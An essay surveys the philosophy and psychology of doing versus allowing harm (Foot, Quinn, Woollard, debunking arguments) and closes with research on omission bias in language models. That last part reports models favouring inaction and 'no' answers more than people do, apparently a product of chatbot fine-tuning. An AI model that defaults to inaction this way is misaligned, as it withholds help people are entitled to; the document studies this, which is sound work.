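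Bennett replies that people wrongly assume keeping still is always a way of allowing a result, because it is so rarely the only way to produce one. He imagines someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by staying put. This does seem to be doing harm, so keeping still isn't enough to make something a case of allowing harm.

Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to answer. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor, while a second assassin waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would still have led to Victor's death, so by Bennett's test Sassan is only negatively relevant to it, even though he fired the bullet. Bennett suggested looking at the time of death instead, since Victor would have died slightly later if Sassan had hesitated. But Howard-Snyder changes the story so that the second assassin would have killed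 Victor at the same moment.

If people have a different distinction in mind from Bennett's, we can infer little about whether theirs matters morally from the fact that his doesn't. Woollard also disputes that Bennett's distinction is morally irrelevant. A person who has to make one of a few specific movements for someone else's sake loses most of his freedom to use his body as he likes, while a person who only has to avoid a few movements keeps most of it.

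### Starting a harmful sequence

Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate, looked at how the agent is related to the events that lead to the harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she described two ways of allowing something to happen. An agent can fail to stop a sequence already under way, as when he lets an animal starve, or remove an obstacle that was holding one back, as when he pulls out a plug and lets the water flow. She later contrasted these with starting a harmful sequence or keeping one going when it would otherwise have stopped, both of which count as doing harm.

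Foot connected the difference between doing and allowing harm to the difference between negative duties, such as duties not to injure or rob people, and positive duties to help them. She thought that negative duties are generally stronger, and used this to explain some puzzling cases in which one death would save five people.

In one case, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge has an innocent man executed for a crime. In another, the driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where it will kill one man instead of five. Foot thinks that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that the judge may not have the innocent man executed. The driver will injure people whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge has to choose between injuring one man and failing to help five. Similarly, Foot thinks doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each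 need a fifth of it rather than to one who needs all of it, but may not kill someone to make a serum that would save several people.

Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander. If the bystander does nothing, he only allows five people to die, so by Foot's reasoning he should not kill one person to save them. Yet many people think he may divert the trolley. Thomson later concluded, in 2008, that he may not. She argued that few people would divert the trolley onto themselves, and that someone who wouldn't make that sacrifice may not impose it on a stranger. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't require people to sacrifice their own lives, but that there is still reason to reduce the number of deaths. If he is right, Foot's distinction needs an exception for diverting threats that already exist.

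Foot still regarded the difference as large. Even a parent's duty to feed starving children, which is about as strict as a duty to help can be, doesn't permit murder to get them food. But she thought allowing harm can sometimes be as serious as doing it. A man who starves his child to death, for example, can be as guilty of murder as one who poisons his child. She also suspected that if someone let a beggar die in order to use his body for medical research, people would see this as violating a negative duty.

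Quinn objected that people can allow harm even when no harmful sequence is already under way. He imagined a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day the man rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man only allows this death, but it seems odd to say that his neighbour was already in danger before he left. Woollard answers that the sequence must be suitably independent of the agent but need not have started before he acted. She accepts that Foot never explained what makes a sequence independent in this way.

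### A say over one's own body

Foot found the difference between the two kinds of duty in ordinary morality, but that doesn't show that ordinary morality is correct. Quinn tried to justify the difference. He thought that a person does harm when his most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows harm when that contribution is a failure to prevent it. He argued that people's bodies are their own only if they have strong rights against others' harmful actions.

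Suppose someone is lying trapped on the road, and the only way to get five people to hospital in time is to drive over him. If killing were no worse than letting die, the driver would only have to compare what this man would lose with what the others would gain. He would be spared only if his loss were greater than their gain, whether or not he objected. Quinn concluded that the man's body would then seem "to belong to the human community" rather than to him.

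Quinn therefore holds that people may not kill one person to save five others merely because five lives are more than one. This protection depends on the person's wishes, since a say over one's body would be strange if it didn't include the power to consent. The protection must outweigh the greater needs of others in at least some cases, but other considerations can override it.

Woollard objects that Quinn relies on a difference between action and inaction without explaining it. For example, he doesn't say why pushing a boulder couldn't also count as failing to leave it where it is. Howard-Snyder objects, more fundamentally, that many other rules would give people some control over their bodies, such as one that put rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. That rule would be arbitrary, but she can't see that Quinn gives any better reason for giving priority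 to rights against being harmed. Tamara Horowitz argues on psychological grounds that the intuitions behind Quinn's cases may only reflect how people react to losses and gains.

### Protection from imposition

Woollard tries to fill the gaps in both Foot's account and Quinn's. She distinguishes facts that can be links in the chain of events leading to a harm, such as a boulder's rolling downhill, from facts that are normally only background conditions, such as the absence of a wall to stop it. On her account, someone does harm if his behaviour is a link in the chain, and allows harm if his behaviour is only a background condition.

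In her cases, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital, and a car stands between Victor and a rolling boulder. If the car is Bob's and he drives it away, he counts as allowing harm, because he stops his own property from protecting Victor. If the car is Victor's and Bob drives it away, he does harm, because he takes away Victor's own protection.

Woollard then describes two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone else. If Bob pushes a boulder onto Victor, he intrudes on Victor's body, which she calls causal imposition. If Bob has a duty to use his car to stop a boulder, Victor's need intrudes on Bob's control over his own things, which she calls normative imposition. She argues that nothing really belongs to people unless they have some protection against both, and that this is why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If someone with a spare umbrella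 doesn't share it, the person beside him gets wet, but no one has violated that person's authority over his body.

This argument is a better answer to Howard-Snyder than Quinn's, because a rule about the upper and lower halves of the body would not give people the same protection from either kind of intrusion. The argument also implies that no one may kill one person to save several others from the same fate, even though that would have the best outcome. But Woollard thinks someone may destroy one rare tree to save several, because a tree has no authority over itself to violate.

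She regards the protection as significant but not absolute. A driver might have to let his car suffer serious damage to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. But if the protection disappeared whenever something important was at stake, people's bodies would not really be theirs. So Bob may not push a boulder onto Victor even to save his own life, although he may refuse to give up his life to save Victor.

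An opponent could say that people's bodies belong to them only in some weaker sense that doesn't distinguish between doing and allowing harm. Woollard replies that people would then have to let their bodies be used for others whenever this prevented a greater harm, and would have no real freedom to use them for their own purposes. This is a severe demand, but people who already think that morality requires great sacrifices may accept it. Her argument is therefore most persuasive to people who are confident that their bodies belong to them in the stronger sense.

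Her classification of cases is also open to dispute. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger only removes a part that holds back a spring. Since the gun belongs to the person who fires it, her original rule would make a shooting a case of allowing harm. She avoids this by adding that the part is a link in the chain leading to the death, rather than just a barrier. A review of her 2015 book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, argues that her account still fails to cover some clear cases of doing harm.

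The two protections may not both apply when the agent is a machine, such as a self-driving car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argued in 2020 that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, so reasons based on the victim would apply to them too. But reasons based on the agent's point of view might not apply to a machine with no subjective experience. A machine might then have to avoid doing harm but lack a person's freedom to allow it.

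### How much the difference weighs

McMahan's work on withdrawing aid helped defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm answer some objections, but he describes the aims of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* as partly sceptical. Suppose someone must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. If he lets them die, one more person dies than if he kills. McMahan finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in a whole human life.

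Quinn would answer that the comparison ignores that a person's life is theirs to give. This is a serious reply, but it makes the doctrine very demanding. A harm weight of 2, which roughly fits the average reluctant participant in the vaccine experiment, would allow killing one person to save five, because one death counted twice is still less than five. Forbidding this by weighing harms requires a harm weight of more than 5. The alternative is a constraint that doesn't simply multiply harm by a fixed number.

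The distinction is harder to apply when someone allows a harm that she herself set in motion. Jason Hanna imagines someone who has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the person who is about to drink from it. If she stays silent, she only fails to prevent the consequences of what she did earlier. Hanna thinks she must warn this one person even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her silence is worse than allowing a harm she had no part in. But if an unconscious man were blocking the only road, it would be wrong to drive over him to deliver the warning, even if five people were about to drink the tea. Her silence is therefore easier to justify than doing harm. Defenders of the doctrine have to explain why it should fall between doing harm and ordinary cases of allowing it.

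Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raised a different problem in 2021. Almost everything people do has unforeseeable effects in the distant future, and some of them will be harmful. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, it seems that people should do as little as possible. Acting may be just as likely to cause benefits as harms, but they argue that doing good has no special moral weight to match that of doing harm. Few people could accept that they should do as little as possible, so the argument is a reason to limit the doctrine or give it up.

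Charlotte Unruh responded in 2023 by linking the doctrine to ex ante risk, the risk people face as judged before anyone knows the outcome. If the special objection to doing harm applies only when an act raises someone's ex ante risk, it doesn't apply to ordinary acts with unforeseeable effects. A vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000 but prevents a disease that would kill 10 lowers the risk for a child whose parents know nothing more about that child's risk. With this limit, the doctrine would give the parents no reason to refuse the vaccine.

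## Whether the psychology shows the intuition to be mistaken

Defenders of the doctrine often rely on intuitions, which are judgments about a case that people make without working through the reasons. Many people immediately feel that it would be wrong for a driver to run over a man trapped on the road, even to get five others to hospital. If psychologists can explain that reaction without assuming that it is correct, it may be poor evidence about morality, because people might have it even if it were mistaken.

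Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Applied to doing and allowing harm, it has three premises:

1. The intuition that doing harm is worse comes from a particular psychological process.
2. That process does not respond to whether doing harm really is worse.
3. The intuition is the main evidence that doing harm is worse.

If all three are true, the distinction loses most of its support, though it could still be correct by chance.

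### Testing the premises

Some such process probably contributes to the intuition, though psychologists disagree about whether it is perceived causation, loss aversion or a useful rule applied too broadly. Cushman and Young's proposal that people make the causal judgment before the moral one would help a debunker most, because it doesn't assume that people hold any moral principle about acts and omissions.

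It is harder to show that the process doesn't respond to moral truth. If people condemn acts more because acts seem to cause more, the debunker must also argue that this kind of causing doesn't matter morally. Spranca and colleagues hold that the only morally relevant question about causation is whether another option would have led to a different outcome, and on that test John's silence caused Lendl's stomach ache as much as a recommendation would have. But Foot and Woollard think it matters a great deal how an agent is connected to a harm, so they would say that people's causal judgments respond to a morally important difference. The psychology can't settle this disagreement. Henne and colleagues suspect that causal judgments depend on how easily an alternative comes to mind, which nobody considers morally important. If that turned out to be true, the debunker's case would be stronger.

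The premise that intuition is the main evidence for the distinction fits Kamm well, since the review of her *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her usual aim as finding principles that reflect her own intuitions about cases. It fits Quinn and Woollard less well, because they also argue that people's bodies would not really be their own without the distinction. That argument rests on an intuition too, but the intuition is about a general principle, so explaining how people react to trolleys and boulders may not undermine it. Wider moral theories offer less support for the distinction than one might expect. The same review credits Kamm with showing that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which tests acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, presupposes that the distinction matters and so can't be used to establish it.

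Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that philosophers' intuitions were more reliable than other people's in the dilemmas they tested. The order and wording of the cases influenced philosophers, even those who specialised in the issues, as much as anyone else. However, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) reported that expert ethicists are less susceptible to some other well-known biases.

These effects also don't directly show that the distinction is a mistake. If people judge every case more harshly after reading a shocking one, they may still judge acts worse than omissions by the same amount. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free* that even if wording rarely changes which intuitions people have, its effect on the strength of those intuitions still matters. This is a difficulty for defenders of the doctrine, because they need to know how much more justification doing harm requires,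 and much of their evidence for that is the strength of the intuitions.

### Baron's argument from goals

In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) tries to defend consequentialism without relying on intuitions about cases. Consequentialism is the view that the best decision is the one with the best expected consequences. Baron asks what reasons people have to endorse any norm. He argues that they can't appeal to norms they already hold, because those are in question, which leaves only their goals, both selfish and altruistic.

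He then compares a norm against harmful acts with a norm against both harmful acts and harmful omissions, counting effort and regret as harms. If everyone else follows the first norm, a person loses help that others would have given under the second, when its benefit would outweigh the burden on them. So people have a reason to want others to follow the second norm, but no reason to want the distinction between acts and omissions for its own sake.

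Baron's main example is a girl with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She has every reason to want others to follow a norm that requires vaccinating her. If someone refuses because he doesn't want to put anyone at risk by acting, her chance of death is twice what it would be with the vaccine. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument, and he reports that presenting it to participants in an earlier study largely eliminated the bias.

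This argument lies behind his definition of bias as thinking that keeps people from their goals, selfish or altruistic. Baron and Ritov stress that people can be biased in this sense without breaking any rule they accept. In one study that Baron describes, 48% of those who would vote against a 100% petrol tax thought that the tax would do more good than harm. Of these, 75% gave as a reason that it would harm some people. They had not miscalculated, but they were biased by Baron's definition because they knowingly rejected what they considered the better outcome.

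Baron assumes that only consequences count when he says that people have no reasons for endorsing norms except their goals. He defines goals as criteria for ranking states of affairs, and he excludes any goal that comes from a moral conviction. He allows that people might simply dislike being harmed by acts more than by omissions, as some patients might accept having treatment withheld but not want to be killed. A norm that respected this wish would have good consequences. But under this definition, someone who thinks that killing wrongs the victim, whatever it achieves, can't give that as a reason. Baron leaves such convictions out to avoid begging the question, which seems fair to both sides until he concludes that nothing else counts. His argument shows that everyone has a reason to want help from others, which few defenders of the doctrine would deny.

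The vaccine example is also unusually favourable to Baron because the same child faces both risks. The man trapped on the road gains nothing from a norm that lets the driver run over him. Baron could extend his reasoning by supposing that six people have to choose a norm before they know which of them will be trapped. If drivers may run over one person to save five, each of the six has a one in six chance of dying, compared with five in six if drivers may not. That is a strong reason to choose the first norm, and experiments that ask people to reason in this impartial way make them more willing to sacrifice one person for several. A defender of the doctrine can reply that the trapped man never made this agreement and that the driver needs his actual consent.

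The two sides may not disagree about vaccines, since Unruh's version of the doctrine gives parents no reason to refuse them. The participants who changed their minds after hearing the Golden Rule argument may therefore have corrected a mistake about vaccines without giving up the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

### Killing as a loss

Tamara Horowitz made a more specific debunking argument in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998). She argued that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make choices, explains the intuitions that Quinn used to support the doctrine. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the description of a choice can move that point.

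The standard example is a disease that will kill 600 people unless officials adopt one of two programmes. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one in three chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a two in three chance that all 600 would die. Both groups were offered the same two programmes, but 72% of the first group chose the certain result and 78% of the second chose the gamble, as recounted in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo 2018).

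According to prospect theory, the reversal occurs because people's reference point shifts from everyone dead to everyone alive, and because each further life gained or lost tends to matter less to them than the one before. Each further life would matter less, for example, if people valued a number of lives by its square root.

| Description | Value of the certain result | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
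| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 |

The certain result has a higher value than the gamble when the outcomes look like gains, and a lower value when they look like losses.

Horowitz applies the same idea to Quinn's rescues. In one, a driver can save either five people or one person elsewhere. The one person seems already lost, so leaving him to die is only a missed gain. In the other, the driver can save the five only by running over a man trapped on the road. That man will live if the driver stops, so his death is a loss. If losses count twice as much as gains, his death counts as 2 and the other person's as 1. Killing then seems worse than letting die, even to people who don't believe in a moral distinction between them.

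The disease experiment supports only part of this explanation. It shows that wording can move the reference point, but the reversal happens because each further life counts for less, as the square roots illustrate. Doubling both losses in the table would still leave the gamble ahead. Horowitz's explanation depends on losses weighing more than equal gains, which is a different feature of prospect theory and needs evidence from elsewhere.

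Weighting losses more heavily than gains also doesn't readily produce a prohibition, since a weight of 2 on harms still allows killing one person to save five. Even if people value lives by the square root of their number, the five count as 2.24 and the trapped man, whose death is weighted double, counts as 2. A slightly heavier weight on losses would reverse that result, but prospect theory explains why killing seems worse than letting die more naturally than it explains why killing seems forbidden.

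People's answers vary with the numbers. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a character named Harry can save people from a terrorist attack with a plan that will kill a bystander. Participants were about evenly split on whether he should kill one person to save two. Most were confident that he should kill one to save 100, and most were confident that he should not kill 99 to save 100. In a second study, the average answers were nearly identical for killing one to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200.

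Nelkin and colleagues think these people may accept threshold deontology, the view that rights forbid some harmful acts until enough is at stake. But counting harms twice as much as benefits would give the same results. Killing one to save two breaks even, killing one to save 100 is clearly worth it, and killing 99 to save 100 counts as a harm of 198 against a benefit of 100. The answers therefore fit both Quinn's view that people have rights against harm which other considerations can override and Horowitz's view that people merely weigh losses more heavily.

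### Replies to Horowitz

Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, examined whether Kahneman and Tversky's work bears on moral theory. According to Colombo, Kamm first argues that losses and gains describe where people end up, while doing and allowing describe how an agent is connected to that result. An agent can impose a loss, fail to prevent one, or deny someone a gain. In the example of Anna and Ben, both rivals lost living seedlings, but only Anna did harm.

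Horowitz could answer that the relevant reference point is what would happen by default, rather than the present. On that view, Anna's rival suffers a loss, while Ben's rival only misses a gain. This fits the experiments better, since Baron and Ritov found that omission bias depended little on the status quo. But it also makes a loss nearly the same as a harm done, so it is unclear whether people object to doing harm because they see it as a loss, or see it as a loss because they object to it.

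Kamm's second argument is that the distinction, properly understood, doesn't change with the wording. She thinks every option in the disease problem allows harm, because it is the disease that kills people. If so, the reversal doesn't come from people mistaking one way of causing death for another.

Colombo accepts that the two distinctions differ but thinks Kamm's second argument assumes a definition of doing harm, when the debunker is questioning the intuitions that such definitions come from. The debunker can also point out that people do change their choices when the wording changes. Colombo suggests that describing the outcomes in terms of people dying makes 400 certain deaths seem like something the decision-maker would do, so participants gamble to avoid doing it. On this reading, the moral distinction explains the framing effect instead of the reverse. Colombo concludes that wording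 can mislead people in unclear cases like this one, but probably not when they compare drowning someone with failing to rescue him. This is plausible, but Colombo reports no new experiment to test it.

van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, objects that Horowitz misunderstands how people use intuitions. They don't only react to cases. They also reflect on their reactions, and van Roojen argues that once this is taken into account, Horowitz has not undermined Quinn's argument. The disease problem shows why reflection might matter. Someone who sees that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same result has a reason to give up one of the two choices. Someone who sees that Quinn's driver would kill in one case and let die in the other has found a real difference, and may decide that it matters.

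This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that explaining an intuition is enough to discredit it. The reply is weaker if the same process produces both the first reaction and the later approval. In the tennis experiment, for example, participants may have made their judgments first and then come up with written reasons to support them.

### Greene's argument from physical force

Joshua Greene's debunking argument is broader. It targets the deontological view that some acts are wrong even when they prevent greater harm. *Moral judgments and intuitions*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises his 2008 version, in which he argues that the intuitions behind this view come from an emotional reaction to "up-close and personal" violence, and that this reaction is an accident of evolution.

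Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* (2024), defend a more careful version. Their best evidence concerns a man on a footbridge whose body would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. In one study, 59% of participants approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, but only 31% approved of pushing him by hand. Almost nobody thinks the choice between a switch and a push should matter. If a friend called from the footbridge for advice, we wouldn't ask which method was available. So people have a reason to distrust the part of their reaction that depends on pushing.

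Caviola and Greene admit that calling the physical contact irrelevant is a value judgment, which no experiment can establish. Selim Berker had objected in 2009 that Greene's argument depends entirely on judgments of this kind and that the neuroscience contributes nothing to it. Caviola and Greene can reply that the evidence still matters, because without it nobody would have known that contact was influencing people's verdicts.

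The argument is much weaker against the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because there is no similar agreement that the distinction is morally irrelevant. People who learn that their judgment was influenced by pushing tend to be embarrassed, or at least find the influence hard to defend. When they learn that the difference between an act and an omission influenced them, they often say that it is a perfectly good reason. Caviola and Greene list omission bias among the psychological obstacles to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever most improves overall well-being. But to show that the bias is an error, they would need a premise that their opponents reject.

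Greene's own position also relies on intuitions. He says that consequentialist reasoning starts from a few very general premises, for example that happiness is good and suffering is bad. These premises are hard to doubt, but anyone who rejects every belief that has a psychological explanation would have to reject them too.

### A sound rule of thumb

One view between the doctrine and its debunkers is that the asymmetry is a good rule for ordinary life but not a basic moral truth. Caviola and Greene explain that the asymmetry could arise because people learn to feel bad about types of action, such as violence, that have usually turned out badly, and the feeling persists in the rare case where violence would save lives. The two reject absolute constraints in imaginary cases with no uncertainty, but call them "essential guardrails" for people trying to do good in practice.

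Several reasons support such a rule. Acts usually reveal more about a person's intentions than omissions do. People who interfere often misjudge the effects, especially when they have a stake in the result, and leaving things alone at least avoids adding a new mistake. A person can also meet every duty not to harm at once, but nobody could meet an unlimited duty to help everyone in need. Spranca and colleagues add that people who don't expect others to rescue them take more care of themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm.

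Each of these grounds applies only in some cases. The first doesn't apply when people judge their own options, since a parent doesn't need to infer her own intentions from what she does. The worry about misjudged effects weakens when others have measured the risks, as in a large vaccine trial. The limit on helping is irrelevant when helping takes almost no effort and only one person can do it. None of these grounds applies to Ben, because he wants the seedlings dead, knows what the frost will do and would only have to flick a switch to save them. If the rule of thumb were the only reason to judge omissions more leniently, there would be no reason to judge Ben more leniently than Anna.

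A person overextends the rule by following it when the reasons for it no longer apply and following it leads to more harm. Refusing the vaccine in Baron's example is a clear case, but another study he describes is less clear. Participants imagined ruling an island with equal numbers of bean growers and wheat growers, and had to accept or reject a final trade offer. Most rejected any offer that lowered one group's income to raise the other's, even if the loss was a small fraction of the gain and fell on the richer group. Their intentions were good and they knew the effects, so the usual reasons for avoiding harm seem not to apply. But they may also have thought it unfair to lower one group's income to benefit another, which is a different principle.

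People can misjudge whether the grounds have lapsed. A man on a footbridge may feel sure that pushing a stranger will stop the trolley when it won't. Nelkin and colleagues cite evidence that when an experimenter calls an outcome certain, participants often substitute their own, lower estimate of its probability. Some may therefore refuse to kill one person to save five because they doubt that the five would live. That doubt would make their refusal more reasonable than it looks, and weaker evidence that they consider killing worse in itself than letting die.

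Baron separates the standard for judging decisions from the best practical advice for people with human limitations, and accepts that a rule which ignores consequences could be the best advice. He doubts that this is true in these cases, partly because many people don't show the biases at all. He cites work by Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan in which people without such biases were at least as successful and wealthy as people with them, though nobody checked whether they behaved worse towards others.

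The rule-of-thumb view also supports only part of what defenders of the doctrine believe. They think the driver would wrong the trapped man even if everyone knew that running him over would save five. On the rule-of-thumb view, drivers should be extremely reluctant to run someone over, but the man would have no special complaint if the facts were certain and there were no further effects.

### What evidence could change minds

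Horowitz's explanation would gain support if the asymmetry disappeared when experimenters held gains and losses equal. Colombo notes that such cases are hard to design, but Woollard's two cases of a man who takes a safety net to save his wife suggest a way. The man owns the net in one case and the victim owns it in the other, but in both the victim ends up worse off than if the man had done nothing. If people condemn him equally in both cases, the result would support Horowitz's explanation. If they condemn him much more for taking the victim's net, they must be responding to something besides a loss measured from inaction. Horowitz could say that ownership moves the reference point, but then the reference point would already depend on a view about what belongs to whom.

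Defenders who rely on cases should become less confident if small changes of wording made the asymmetry appear and disappear in clear cases, such as drowning someone and failing to rescue him. They should also become less confident if people gave up the asymmetry after learning how it arises, or if the Golden Rule argument worked as well for the man on the road as it did for vaccines. The results would depend on the method, since Nelkin and colleagues found that people answer differently when they compare options side by side than when they consider each alone. It isn't obvious which answers we should trust more.

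If evidence showed that people who keep to the rule do less harm over a lifetime than people who weigh each case, Baron would have a reason to recommend the rule. But he would be recommending it for its consequences, so the evidence would not persuade him that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. Woollard could accept almost any psychological explanation of how people react to cases involving boulders and trolleys. To change her mind, a critic would need a philosophical argument showing that people's bodies can belong to them without special protection against harm.

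## Omission bias in language models

Fear of punishment and expected regret may help explain why people prefer inaction, but neither obviously applies to a language model. If language models also favour inaction, they may have learned the preference from human writing or during fine-tuning.

### Early tests

In an early study from 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues gave newly generated dilemmas to people and to two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both the people and the models found harm less permissible when it was a means to a good end than when it was a side effect. Whether the harm came from an act or an omission made no clear difference to their judgments.

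Models also disagreed about the trolley problem. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the advice two OpenAI models gave when asked 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%, and most of the rest avoided a clear answer. o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, recommended pulling the lever in 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but o1-mini did in 40.1% of its answers. So o1-mini had no general reluctance to act, although these dilemmas can't separate a willingness to act from a willingness to sacrifice one person for five.

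The CNI model is meant to separate such tendencies. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) applied it to language models that discussed dilemmas in groups of two or three. Groups were more willing than single models to approve of harming one person to benefit others. Discussion shifts people's judgments in a similar way by making them more sensitive to consequences, whereas some groups of models became less sensitive to norms.

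### Comparing models with people

The most direct comparison with people is in the four studies of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In Study 1, four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as a person might.

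Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, as when deciding whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, set costs and benefits against a moral rule. In these, the models usually favoured inaction, and more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. A model that merely followed rules would favour acting when a rule required it.

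In Study 2, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" stood for different choices. The models still favoured inaction, though most of them were also biased towards answering "no". Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases, but Dolan reports that people did not. In these everyday cases, the models seem to have shown a bias that the human participants lacked, rather than amplified a human one. People's answers resemble the results of the 2017 experiments on dividing money, which found no reliable preference for being selfish by doing nothing.

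404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* compares how people and the four models answered questions about helping others. Suppose your roommate needs help. If you are on an important call, helping her requires an act, because you have to leave the call. If you are already sitting with her and the call hasn't started, you can help by staying where you are. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required an act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required an act, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

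If respondents care only about the outcome, the share who choose inaction in one version should equal the share who choose to act in the other, so the two rates of inaction should add up to 100%. People's rates do, at about 50% each, but the models' rates add up to about 149%. The models must therefore have chosen inaction in both versions of at least roughly half the pairs. The human average is less informative about individuals, since omission bias in some people could cancel out action bias in others.

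### What fine-tuning contributes

To find the source of the biases, Study 4 compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The first was trained only to predict text. Meta had fine-tuned the second as a chatbot, and other researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two did not.

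This is good evidence that something in Meta's chatbot training produced the biases, because all three versions began with the same pretraining. Pretraining on human text alone did not make the original model favour inaction in these tests. Centaur's results also show that fine-tuning doesn't always create the bias. However, Centaur is an imperfect control because it was trained to predict what people choose, so it may have learned to avoid a bias that people don't have.

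Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier made a stronger claim to Dolan, that efforts to align the model had induced them. The weaker claim is better supported, since the comparison covers one family of models and companies fine-tune their models in different ways. A company usually trains a model to imitate examples of good answers, then rewards the answers that raters prefer, and may add training to refuse harmful requests. Comparing the finished chatbot with the original model can't show which of these stages contribute to the biases.

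Another difficulty is that a model trained only to predict text hasn't been trained to answer questions. If it answered at random, it would choose inaction half the time in each version of a question and show no bias on average. Fine-tuning could then seem to create a preference for inaction when the original model had no stable preferences. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how often the original model chooses the same outcome in both versions, as well as how often it chooses inaction.

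*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) illustrates the problem with a different inconsistency, in which models choose options when acting that they reject when judging. A text-predicting model gave the wrong option a probability 0.041 higher when acting than when judging. But the researchers could compare this model with its fine-tuned version only by having both complete plain text, which measures chatbots inaccurately, so they treat the figure as descriptive, not as a validated comparison. They could test later training stages more reliably in the chatbot's own format, and found a gap of 0.015 already present after the model had learned from examples, before any training on preferences. Testing for omission bias stage by stage would reveal much more about its origin than comparing the first model with the last.

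Training on people's preferences could produce omission bias even if people don't show it in their own choices. Raters may penalise a chatbot more for recommending a drastic step that could go wrong than for recommending that someone leave things alone. That would be omission bias in judging an adviser. The pooled human studies found larger effects for blame than for decisions. Study 4 doesn't test this explanation, but researchers could test it by asking raters to score advice on both versions of a reversed-default pair.

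### How OMIT selects its dilemmas

Thirteen dilemmas are too few to show which kinds of case produce the bias, so Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, OMIT, from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an earlier collection. They discarded 19 in which neither option clearly counted as inaction. GPT-5 rewrote the rest as reversed-default pairs, of which 657 were usable.

In one pair of scenarios, you are short of money and have promised to repay an old debt to a relative who is now rich. In the first version, you haven't started the payment. In the second, you have scheduled a transfer that will go through tomorrow unless you cancel it. In both, you can keep your promise or keep the money. But someone who has scheduled a payment has presumably already decided to make it, so leaving it alone could reflect respect for that decision as well as a preference for inaction.

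The instructions for rewriting the dilemmas avoid a problem that Baron and Goodwin found in human experiments. Anyone else who is about to act is never the decision-maker's superior, because deference could then explain a model's choice not to intervene. That person must also be present in both versions, like the friend in the deer example.

The researchers then looked for pairs that different moral theories would decide differently. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer each pair five times, in turn as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a contractualist and a care ethicist, who gives special weight to relationships and the needs of vulnerable people. They dropped the 256 pairs for which all five roles gave the same pattern of answers. Of the remaining 401, they kept the 218 in which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.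 The utilitarian and the Kantian were on opposite sides in 166 of these.

The tested models received no such roles. They saw the two versions separately and had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons.

### Results for thirteen models

Lee and colleagues tested eight models in their main study and five more in a supplement. The table gives the share of pairs with each pattern of answers.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Act in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
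|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
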